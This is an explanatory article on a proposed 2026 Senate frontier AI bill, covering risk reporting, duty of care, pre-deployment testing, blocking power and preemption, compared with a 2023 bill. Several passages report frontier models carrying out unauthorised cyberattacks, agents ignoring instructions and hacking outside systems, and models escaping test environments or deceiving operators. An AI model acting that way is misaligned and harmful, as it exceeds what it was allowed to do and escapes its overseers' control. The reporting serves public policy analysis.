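# The Thune–Klobuchar Senate AI bill: risk reporting, company mitigation duties and the dispute over pre-deployment testing

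## What frontier AI models are and how Congress could regulate them

The Thune–Klobuchar Senate AI bill is a proposed United States law on the most serious risks of the most advanced AI models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated it in 2026. It would make the companies that build these models responsible for reducing those risks, but the negotiators disagreed over whether government testing before a model's release should be voluntary or required. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled before the senators had introduced a bill or published a text. The public therefore knows the bill's terms only from press reports, which any later text would override.

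### Frontier models and the risks lawmakers name

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

"Among the most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have mostly defined frontier models by computing power, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that the thresholds differ considerably. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) whose developer had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same test. In the European Union, the heaviest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth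 of the American figure, and the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model directly.

This measure is attractive because a developer can estimate the operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But a larger model is not necessarily more dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made that objection in September 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, saying that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. Outsiders also have trouble telling which models exceed the threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had estimates for only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos was not one of them, although its reported ability to find thousands of software flaws on its own had alarmed the White House a month earlier.

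Lawmakers are concerned about two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, where a person uses a model for harm, for instance to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or to attack computer systems. The second, which policy papers call loss of control, is that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Loss of control was largely hypothetical a few years ago, but by December 2026 frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Some senators also worry that models will improve themselves or build their successors without human direction. In a November letter from his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, urged his party's leaders to consider banning the practice.

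CSIS found that recent state laws call a harm "catastrophic" only above a threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. All the state bills it compared cover weapons and cyberattacks, and most now include loss of control. Cruz described a narrower scope for the Senate effort, writing that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A law limited to those two threats would impose no new duty on a developer whose model breaks out of a test environment and into another company's servers.

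### Four legal tools

A developer might find, shortly before release, that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Congress could respond with any of four tools.

- Risk reporting: the developer must tell the government, or the public, what it has found.
- A mitigation duty: the developer must bring the risk down, and may choose how, perhaps by retraining the model to refuse such requests or by limiting who can use it.
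- Pre-deployment testing: government scientists or outside specialists try to get the model to help with the virus before the public can use it. Testing may be opt-in, so that it happens only if the developer agrees, or mandatory.
- Blocking power: an official or a court can forbid the release until the developer has fixed the problem.

A law may contain any of these without the others. California's S.B. 53 is mainly a reporting law. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. S.B. 53 also lacks the shutdown provision that made S.B. 1047 so contentious.

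Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes two bills that take other approaches. One, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI. The other, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. The executive branch acted without a new statute on June 12, 2026, when it used export controls, the rules on what may go to foreigners, to cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for everyone who was not a US citizen.

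Each tool makes up for a weakness in another, so leaving one out weakens oversight. A reporting duty depends on how well the developer looks for problems. Outside testers can find problems the developer missed, but if nobody can block a release, the developer can read their results and release the model anyway. An official who can block a model but cannot test it has to rely on the company's account or guess.

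Who should test a model may also depend on the risk being tested. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that a test for help with biological or nuclear weapons might require national security expertise, which points to government testers (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide thought a private tester might have the skills to test a model's ability to deceive its operators and escape its test environment.

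### Duty of care and preemption

A mitigation duty can be a list of required precautions or a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road. No statute lists everything a careful driver does, and after a crash a court considers what a reasonable driver would have done. A duty of care is appealing for AI because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology, whereas a list of precautions written in 2026 might be useless by 2028. But a developer cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough, and courts usually settle the question only after someone has been hurt, which works poorly when the harm is an epidemic.

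Giving an official the power to question developers earlier would partly address that worry. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law where the two conflict. Congress can go further and bar states from regulating a subject at all, or it can set a minimum standard that states may exceed. The choice matters because California, New York and Illinois have approved their own frontier AI laws. A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would displace state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

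Cruz argues for preemption on the grounds that developers face a "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules. Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with something weaker. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a September 16 letter asking Senate leaders for a strong federal floor that states could add to. Much of the dispute depends on how strong the federal law would be, because preemption combined with mandatory testing is very different from preemption combined with a reporting duty that California already imposes.

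### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office at the centre of the testing dispute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which companies can legally decline to sign. By the middle of 2026, according to CSIS, it had agreements to evaluate models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No statute establishes the office. A bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would write it into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reshape the office, just as one has already renamed it.

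### The senators and the path of a bill

Four senators matter most to what follows.

- John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is the majority leader, and he told Axios in September that for frontier models "guardrails there make sense to me", as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, reported.
- Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and with it CAISI.
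- Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota is the lead Democratic negotiator.
- Maria Cantwell of Washington is the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, or ranking member, but had no part in the negotiations, and in October she published a framework of her own with federal safety standards and continuous testing.

A bill formally exists once a senator, called its sponsor, introduces it. Colleagues who sign on are co-sponsors, and having names from both parties suggests that the bill could attract enough votes to pass. The bill then goes to a committee, in this case most likely Commerce. It usually goes no further unless the committee's chair decides to hold a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate.

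In practice, only the majority leader can decide what comes up on the Senate floor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* explains that he typically needs either unanimous consent or a supermajority. Unanimous consent is quicker: the leader or another senator asks to take up a bill, or even to pass it immediately, and the request succeeds unless at least one senator objects.

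The slow way exists because Senate rules do not let a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can filibuster, which means they keep talking or threaten to. To stop them, the leader needs to win a cloture vote, which requires three-fifths of all senators, or 60 when every seat is filled. After cloture, the Congressional Research Service notes, consideration can continue for another 30 hours, and a contested bill may need one cloture vote to begin debate and another to finish it. So one determined senator cannot defeat a bill that has 60 supporters, but can use up days of floor time that a leader may not have near the end of a session.

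The House must pass the same text, and the bill then goes to the president. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes overrides as rare. If he neither signs nor vetoes the bill, it normally becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, but it dies if Congress has adjourned in the meantime and he cannot return it. These rules could matter for the Senate draft because Donald Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" in September and opposed new restrictions from Congress, Roll Call reported.

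The bill also has little time left. Democrats won the Senate on November 3, 2026, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported, but the old Congress stays in office until noon on January 3, 2027. During this lame-duck session, senators who have lost or are retiring can still vote. Cruz said in September that any markup of the AI bill would have to happen in the lame-duck session. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by January 3 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and start over in committee.

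They would start over with different senators in key roles. Republicans kept Thune as their leader, according to PBS News' *Senate Republicans vote to keep Thune as leader after election wipeout* (2026), but he will lead a minority and lose control of the floor schedule. Cruz will lose the committee chair, which may go back to Cantwell. Klobuchar won the race for governor of Minnesota and will leave the Senate to take office on January 4, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). Hickenlooper put the new Democratic majority at 56 seats at most, so Democrats would still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

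## The 2023 Thune–Klobuchar bill and its self-certified testing

Thune and Klobuchar had already written one AI bill together. In July 2023, Axios (2023) reported that Thune was quietly circulating a draft that would make companies test their own AI systems and certify the results. On November 15, 2023, he and Klobuchar, joined by two more senators from each party, introduced a version of it as the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a rewritten version in July 2024, but the bill never became law.

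The 2023 bill is separate from the 2026 Senate draft, although press reports link Thune and Klobuchar to both. Unlike the draft, it has a public text, in two versions. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) contains the original, and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) contains the committee's rewrite. Some provisions are milder, such as research on labelling AI-generated content and a rule that online platforms tell users when they are shown it. The bill's system for assessing and testing risky AI is the part relevant to the 2026 dispute.

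### Tiers that depend on use

The bill regulated two tiers of AI system. A high-impact system made decisions about people's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The committee added government services to this list. A critical-impact system was used in criminal justice, to run critical infrastructure, or to identify people without their consent from biometric data, such as images of their faces. In either tier, the system also had to pose a significant risk to safety or threaten constitutional rights. The bill exempted systems that only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency used.

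Neither definition mentions computing power or a model's capabilities. The same model could therefore be unregulated in a bookshop, high-impact at a bank that used it to decide on loans, and critical-impact at a power company. Even a simple program might count as critical-impact if it controlled the valves of a chemical plant. The most capable model in the world would fall outside both tiers if people used it only to write emails and code. If a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer still would not have had to give the government a risk assessment or test results unless somebody used the model in one of the listed areas.

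The committee narrowed the definition of critical infrastructure to six kinds, including energy, transport and water, and dropped the original bill's reference to infrastructure in space. But it broadened the critical-impact tier to include systems that merely help a person decide.

The committee's rewrite of "significant risk" mattered more. The original definition described a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability *and* long-duration risk, so read literally, it excluded unlikely disasters. The committee's version covered severe *or* long-lasting harm, and separately any high probability of substantial harm. An improbable catastrophe could then count, provided the system was already in a listed use.

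High-impact systems had lighter duties than critical-impact systems, which were the only ones that had to meet testing standards. A company using a high-impact system had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before putting it into service and every year after that. If the company did not submit a report, the department would order it to do so and could take enforcement action after 15 days.

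### A critical-impact system, step by step

Most duties fell on the deployer, the company that uses an AI system or operates it for others. The developer that built the system had a supporting role, though the committee added that a company doing both jobs had both sets of duties.

An electricity company might, for example, buy an AI system to decide which power lines to disconnect when the grid is overloaded. A bad decision could cut off a hospital, so the system would very likely be critical-impact. The company plans to start using it on July 1.

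Before then, the developer has to give the electricity company whatever information the company reasonably needs for its assessment. This includes an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, a list of permitted and prohibited uses, and the system's known risks. The committee added to this list any risks the developer could reasonably foresee.

The electricity company must complete a risk-management assessment by June 1, at least 30 days before release. The assessment covers the company's policies for managing AI risk, the system's capabilities and expected costs and benefits, the methods for measuring its risks, and the people and money assigned to manage them. The company also has to explain how it decides how much risk management is enough, given its own tolerance for risk. The bill sets no maximum level of danger, so even a reckless company could produce a complete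 assessment.

The company then has 90 days from completing the assessment to send the Commerce Department a report outlining it. If it finishes the assessment on June 1, the report is due on August 30, when the system has been running the grid for 60 days. In both versions of the bill, the 30-day deadline before release applies to doing the assessment, not sending it. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, instead wrote in the institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* that the department would have the assessment 30 days before release.

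The department could ask follow-up questions, but the company did not have to reveal trade secrets or confidential business information. Both versions explicitly barred the department from blocking the system's release because of what it read.

After release, the company has to update its assessment at least every two years, which is a long interval for software that a developer might replace several times a year. If the company has made no significant changes to the system, the update may just record that. The update must also summarise, as far as practicable, any significant gap between how the company expected the system to perform and how it did.

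### Testing standards and self-certification

The assessment had to describe a documented process of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). In engineering, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. A grid controller could pass verification but fail validation if its specification left out hospitals. The bill's definition of TEVV also included robustness tests, data quality standards, continued monitoring, and methods for detecting abilities or behaviour that nobody had designed into the system.

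The senators took TEVV from the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary practices that NIST had published in January 2023 but had no power to enforce. The 2023 bill would have authorized the Commerce Department to turn such practices into binding standards for critical-impact systems.

The bill gave the department 180 days to set up an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and consumer groups, and a year to produce a three-year plan for certification. The department could not issue any standard until it had submitted the plan to the committee and to Congress. Each standard then had to go out for public comment, and would ordinarily take effect six months to a year after the department issued it. If the department used the full year for its plan, the first standard would not normally have applied until at least 18 months after the bill became law. Until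 a standard existed, the department could not enforce the testing requirements it would contain.

If, for example, the department issued a standard requiring any system that controls an electricity grid to cope with a set of simulated storms, the electricity company would run the simulations, judge the results and certify compliance to the department. It would not need an outside laboratory, and government scientists would not have to repeat the tests. The original bill headed this provision "Self-certification of compliance". The committee cut the word "self" from the heading but did not change the arrangement.

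Under the 2023 bill, a company could not issue a certificate if it knew, or would have known using reasonable care, that the certificate was materially false. It therefore could not avoid blame by declining to look at its own test results. This duty covered only the accuracy of the certificate, not the safety of the system, but it was the closest the bill came to the broader duty of care that negotiators discussed in 2026.

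A company could also apply for a temporary exemption from a standard. The department could grant one if the exemption served the public interest and helped the company develop or evaluate a feature at least as safe as the standard required.

### Penalties and the power to stop a system

The secretary of commerce was the main enforcer and could fine a violator up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever was greater. The committee replaced the transaction's value with the value of the AI product, so a violation involving a $20 million system could bring a fine of up to $40 million. It also expressly authorized the secretary to investigate, including after a tip from an outsider.

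The secretary could also ban a company from deploying a system, but only if the company had broken the rules intentionally. Once the secretary had referred a case, the attorney general could sue to collect fines or get a court order against a violation of the certification rules.

For the electricity company, the government's options would have depended on what went wrong.

| Situation | What the government could do |
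|---|---|
| The company's report describes a serious danger, but the company has broken no rule | Ask for more information. It could not block the system on the strength of the report. |
| Tests would expose a fault, but no standard requires them yet | Nothing under the testing provisions. |
| The system fails to meet a standard | Order the company to fix it. If the fix is inadequate, impose a fine or seek a court order. |
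| The company knowingly files a false certificate | Fine it and ban it from deploying the system. |

A company that discovered a failure itself had to notify the department without undue delay, fix the problem and report on it within ten days. In each case, the government could act only if a rule had been broken, so the department could not stop a system that was dangerous in a way no standard anticipated.

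The bill's critical-impact duties applied only to nongovernmental organisations. They would not have covered a city-owned electricity company, even if it used the same system as a private one, or a police department that ran its own facial recognition.

### The case for light rules and Thierer's criticism

Thune argued for the bill in a floor speech on November 28, 2023 (Senator John Thune's office, 2023). He credited the growth of the American internet industry largely to the government's restraint and wanted the same "light touch" for AI. He warned that falling behind China would endanger national security. He contrasted the bill with the European Union's "heavy-handed" rules and with an executive order that President Biden had signed a month earlier. He objected to the order partly because it covered too much, even the algorithms that recommend films, and partly because a later president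 could reverse it, which left companies unable to plan.

This approach centred on self-certification. The main alternative in Congress in 2023 was licensing, which requires developers to get permission before they operate. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a new agency to license powerful AI systems that September. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Thune and Klobuchar argued that self-certification would cause fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and leave more room for innovation. Klobuchar put more weight on the protections, promising "common sense safeguards for the highest-risk applications of AI", such as critical infrastructure, in the announcement from Thune's office, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023).

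Thune also told the Senate that the bill responded "directly and narrowly" to the recent leap in the abilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill also applied to older and simpler software in the listed uses, and it did not cover a foundation model, however capable, unless someone used it in those areas.

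Thierer welcomed much of the bill. He preferred it to licensing because it built on NIST's voluntary framework. He repeated his support at a congressional hearing where Klobuchar questioned him, according to R Street's *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth*. But he wrote that the bill "still represents an expansion of federal AI regulation". He expected more paperwork and slower innovation, and he thought it was unclear who would be responsible for open-source systems that many people modify. He also cited an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, who thought the bill was "jumping the gun" by setting standards before anyone understood what different industries needed. Thierer proposed narrowing the tiers or, preferably, relying on the agencies and courts that already deal with harm in each industry.

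His larger worry was that Commerce might in effect become a licensing regulator by adding certification requirements and threatening fines. The ban on blocking a release after reviewing a report seems to answer this worry only partly, because certification was compulsory wherever a standard applied. A company whose system could not meet the standard could not truthfully certify it, and would then face fines or a court order. A demanding enough standard could therefore keep a system off the market without the department refusing permission. The bill's burden would have depended on the standards, which the senators left the department to write.

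Another weakness of self-certification is that the company with the most to lose from a failed test would have run the test and interpreted the results. Random outside checks would have made a false certificate riskier for the company, but the bill did not require any.

### How far the bill got

The Commerce Committee approved its version on July 31, 2024. Thune asked Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, to bring it to the floor as soon as possible, according to Senator John Thune's office, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). Cantwell, who then chaired the committee, did not formally send the bill to the full Senate until December 18, and the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor lists nothing after that date. The bill had bipartisan sponsors and was far milder than the proposals of 2026, but it lapsed without a floor vote when the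 Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

### What the 2026 draft keeps and changes

Like the 2023 bill, the Senate draft puts the Commerce Department in charge and relies on companies to account for their own precautions. Reuters reported that the draft would let the commerce secretary request proof of reasonable steps, a power that resembles the secretary's ability to ask follow-up questions under the 2023 bill.

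The 2023 bill, however, regulated particular uses of AI, such as running a power grid, and put most of the duties on whoever used AI for them, whereas the 2026 talks focused on frontier models and the companies that build them. Gold quoted Cruz on biological and nuclear threats, which the 2023 tiers did not address. Thune's position had also changed. The guardrails he endorsed to Kight and colleagues in September 2026 were for the most advanced models, whatever their use.

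The newer bill also includes preemption and a power to block unsafe models, neither of which was in the earlier bill. Thierer had noted the absence of preemption in 2023. Stan reported the blocking power on September 14, 2026, citing Reuters. In 2023 the same two senators had expressly denied the secretary any power to block a release after reading a company's risk report.

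## What the 2026 Senate draft would require of developers

A draft of the Senate bill was circulating by September 10, 2026, when Gold reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending congressional staff their comments. The senators did not release it. A different AI bill leaked to the press in mid-October. Anthropic had written that bill and shared it with a few congressional offices, according to a statement by its head of federal affairs quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

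Most of what is known about the senators' own draft comes from two Reuters stories. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, set out the main terms on September 11. She relied on anonymous sources, including two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. By September 15, Reuters had added the commerce secretary's power to request proof, citing an aide and a lobbyist. A Chinese news site's retelling of the second story, 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), contains a few more details. People who leak a bill often have an interest in how it looks. Rozen also stressed that the senators were still negotiating all of it, so these terms describe the draft only as of mid-September.

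| Reported term | Who would hold the duty or power | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Developer | Senate aides, to Rozen |
| Show, on request, that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm | Developer, when the commerce secretary asks | An aide and a lobbyist, to Reuters |
| Send government reviewers to test a company's products | Commerce secretary | The same aide and lobbyist, as 凤凰网 retold it |
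| Block the release of certain unsafe models | Federal government | An aide and the person familiar with the talks, to Rozen |
| Challenge a block in federal court | Developer | An aide and the lobbyist, to Rozen |
| Stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks | Federal government | Both aides, to Rozen |

### Which models and which risks

Rozen wrote that the bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities" and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them, but she gave no threshold. If the senators mean a test of capability instead of computing power, the law could reach the small but dangerous models that Newsom worried about. But someone would have to test a model to know whether the law applied to it, and a developer that had tested very little could say in good faith that it was not covered. It is also unknown whether the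 bill would reach foreign developers or models that anyone can download.

It is also unclear how the draft would treat models that a company uses only internally. The reported blocking power concerns release. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and asked for models to be examined before internal use as well as before public release. None of the reported terms clearly requires this.

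It is just as unclear which risks the bill would cover. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats, and one of Rozen's aides gave similar examples when explaining which state laws the bill would displace. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". It is unclear from either description whether cyberattacks or loss of control would count. Yet Rozen attributed the pressure on Congress partly to AI agents that had ignored instructions and hacked outside systems. A bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would not address such incidents.

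### Letting the company choose its safeguards

As the aides described it, the duty of care would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. None of the reported terms would let the Commerce Department prescribe how.

A company worried about biological weapons can remove certain virology papers from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a second program that reads conversations and cuts off the suspicious ones. It can also restrict advanced biology to laboratories whose identity it has checked, or postpone the release. Refusal training costs relatively little, but users keep finding phrasings that get around it. Removing data is harder to undo with a clever prompt, though it makes the model less useful to people who develop vaccines. Checking customers keeps the model useful to them, but does little good if somebody steals the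 model.

The developer is usually best placed to compare these options because it knows how it built the model and can try each safeguard. According to 凤凰网, Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting the country's lead in AI. A duty that lets companies decide how to do the engineering fits that aim.

The company that chooses the safeguards also loses sales and time because of them, while most of the harm from a bad choice would fall on other people. The letter's signatories therefore wanted government to set binding safety standards, writing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

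Congress could meet much of that objection by having Commerce set the required result and letting each developer choose how to achieve it. For example, Commerce could require that a model give a novice no more help with a pathogen than a textbook and a search engine would. Companies would still choose their mitigations, but they could no longer decide how much danger was acceptable. The reported terms do not include such a standard.

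Rozen's headline refers to "known" major risks, whereas the aides she cited described a general duty to design against catastrophic ones. That difference could also matter a great deal. If the duty covered only known risks, a developer that never tested whether its model could help with pathogens would have nothing to mitigate, so developers would have a reason not to test. The 2023 bill avoided this problem in its rule on false certificates, which also covered what a company would have known with reasonable care. The senators could reuse that language.

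### How a court might judge "reasonable"

Reuters could not immediately determine what would count as "reasonable steps", according to 凤凰网. The senators may not have finished that part, or they may have left "reasonable" undefined on purpose, as legislators often do. A vague word lets the standard change with the technology and allows people who disagree about the details to agree on a text.

American judges have been deciding what is reasonable for a long time, mostly in negligence cases. The best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is necessary if

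B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a filter would cost a developer $20 million and would remove almost all of the risk that its model helps someone start an epidemic costing $1 trillion. If the probability of that epidemic is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million, and leaving out the filter is unreasonable. If the probability is one in 10 million, the expected loss is $100,000, and the formula does not require the filter. With no record of past AI-assisted epidemics to draw on, two honest experts' estimates of the probability could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

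A judge would therefore probably rely on evidence that is easier to check, such as what other developers do, what the company promised in its own safety policy and whether it followed NIST's guidance. But following common practice would not necessarily protect a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. That principle would be useful if the law covered only a handful of developers, who could otherwise keep the legal standard low by all taking few precautions.

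The power to request proof would let the government act before anyone is hurt, as it already can under workplace safety law. Since 1970, American employers have had to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and the Labor Department can cite an employer before any accident happens. The department has to prove that the hazard existed and could feasibly have been reduced. The Senate draft seems to put the burden on the company, which would have to show that its steps were reasonable. The evidence on AI and epidemics is thin, so the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

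How much this matters depends on the penalty, and the reports mention none. They also don't specify whether disaster victims could sue under the federal duty or only the government could enforce it.

### The missing terms on reporting and mitigation plans

Much less is known about risk reporting. Neither Reuters account describes a duty to tell anyone about a dangerous finding. Rozen's headline mentions mitigation, but her story does not describe a written mitigation plan. If the draft contains either, these details are unknown:

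- how serious a risk has to be before the developer must report it;
- whether the report goes to Commerce, to another agency or to the public;
- how soon the developer must send it, and whether it must do so before release;
- whether the developer must submit a mitigation plan, whether an official has to approve the plan, and how the developer would show that it had carried it out.

Without a reporting duty, the secretary's power to request proof would be much weaker, because the secretary would not know what to ask about. The draft covers so few companies that the secretary could send each one a request before every major release, but a company could answer a general question by describing its safeguards in general terms and leaving out an alarming test result. If the law required the company to report that result first, the secretary could ask what it had done about it.

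Commerce could also learn of a problem through a voluntary CAISI test or from an employee who came forward. The secretary could reportedly send reviewers who might find it too, although government testing was the part of the bill the negotiators disagreed on most.

### Blocking a release and going to court

Rozen reported that the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block certain unsafe models, and that a company could challenge a block in federal court. They were still discussing how much power the government would have, and the reported terms could describe at least two different arrangements.

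Under the first arrangement, Commerce issues an order that takes effect immediately, and the company has to sue to lift it. The model stays off the market during the case unless the judge suspends the order. Under the second, Commerce has to ask a judge for an injunction, a court order forbidding the release, and the company may release the model unless the judge grants one. Rozen's description of companies challenging the government's "decision" sounds more like the first, but she also wrote that courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release, which could describe either.

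A judge can make the final decision under both arrangements, so the practical difference is who is harmed by the wait. A developer might win its case after three months but lose its customers to competitors in the meantime. But if a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so an injunction issued a day after release is almost useless. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours or days, which would make the second arrangement less risky, but only if Commerce knew about the release in advance.

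The standard of review would also matter. When a company challenges a federal agency's decision, the judge usually asks whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision rationally, rather than deciding the scientific question afresh. Congress could require stricter review, which would favour developers.

Leaving "reasonable" undefined could favour Commerce. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. But the court also noted that Congress sometimes gives an agency flexibility by using a word such as "reasonable". If the Senate bill gave Commerce that flexibility, a judge might accept the department's view of which safeguards were good enough, provided it had thought the matter through.

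The June export controls had already stopped two of Anthropic's models without any of these provisions. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Commerce lifted all the controls at the end of June but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". According to 凤凰网, President Trump said on September 14 that the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, and hinted that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

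A developer might prefer the blocking power in the Senate draft to a repeat of what happened in June. A statute would at least define what makes a model unsafe and set out how to appeal. But it would be an improvement only if it replaced the use of export controls against American models, and nobody has reported that it would.

### Displacing state laws

The preemption that Rozen's aides described would stop states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks posed by AI models", such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. On that description, a state could still regulate AI in hiring or chatbots for children, but the parts of the California and New York frontier laws that deal with weapons would probably become unenforceable.

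The bill's effect on developers therefore depends on whether its federal duties cover the same risks as its preemption. If both covered only biological and nuclear weapons, a federal duty would replace the state duties on those risks, and states could still regulate loss of control. If the preemption also covered loss of control but the federal duty did not, developers would have no frontier-specific duty on that risk under state or federal law.

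Even if the lists match, the federal duty might differ in kind. California's S.B. 53 is mainly a reporting law, so a federal duty of care would go further in one respect by requiring developers to reduce the danger as well as describe it. But if the bill contained no reporting requirement, the public could learn less about the models than it does now.

Preemption could also affect lawsuits. Most negligence law is state law, and much of it comes from judges' decisions rather than statutes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that had burst during surgery. The Supreme Court held that he could not bring his state negligence claims, because federal regulators had approved the device and a federal law displaced state "requirements" that differed from federal ones. If the Senate bill used similarly broad language and created no federal right to sue, victims of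 an AI-assisted attack might have no claim against the developer, even though the bill imposes a duty of care on developers. A sentence preserving state lawsuits would avoid that result.

### Anthropic's two objections

The senators were close to proposing their bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to sources who spoke to Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress. This account relies on a summary by the financial news service Newsquawk, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power".

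Newsquawk's summary is undated, and copies appear under both July and October. If July were right, Anthropic would have been objecting to an earlier version of the Senate draft than the one Rozen described in September. October is more likely, because even the copy listed under July sits among third-quarter company results and earnings estimates for October 23, 2026. In that case, Punchbowl's story would have come about three weeks after Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill, and after the leak of Anthropic's own bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 20, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company had promised to revise that bill after critics said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

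The first objection suggests that the draft either required no public disclosure or required less than Anthropic wanted. The draft could still have required a confidential report to Commerce. Public disclosure would let independent scientists check a company's claims, and a federal rule would require it of Anthropic's competitors too. The main difficulty is that a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, so the law would have to let companies withhold some findings.

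Newsquawk does not explain what made the injunction power "ongoing". The word most naturally means that Commerce could seek to stop a model at any time, including long after its release. There is a good safety argument for this, because users may find a way around a model's safeguards months later, or a developer may connect the model to new tools that give it abilities it lacked when it was tested. The government could not use the power in either case if it ended on the day of release.

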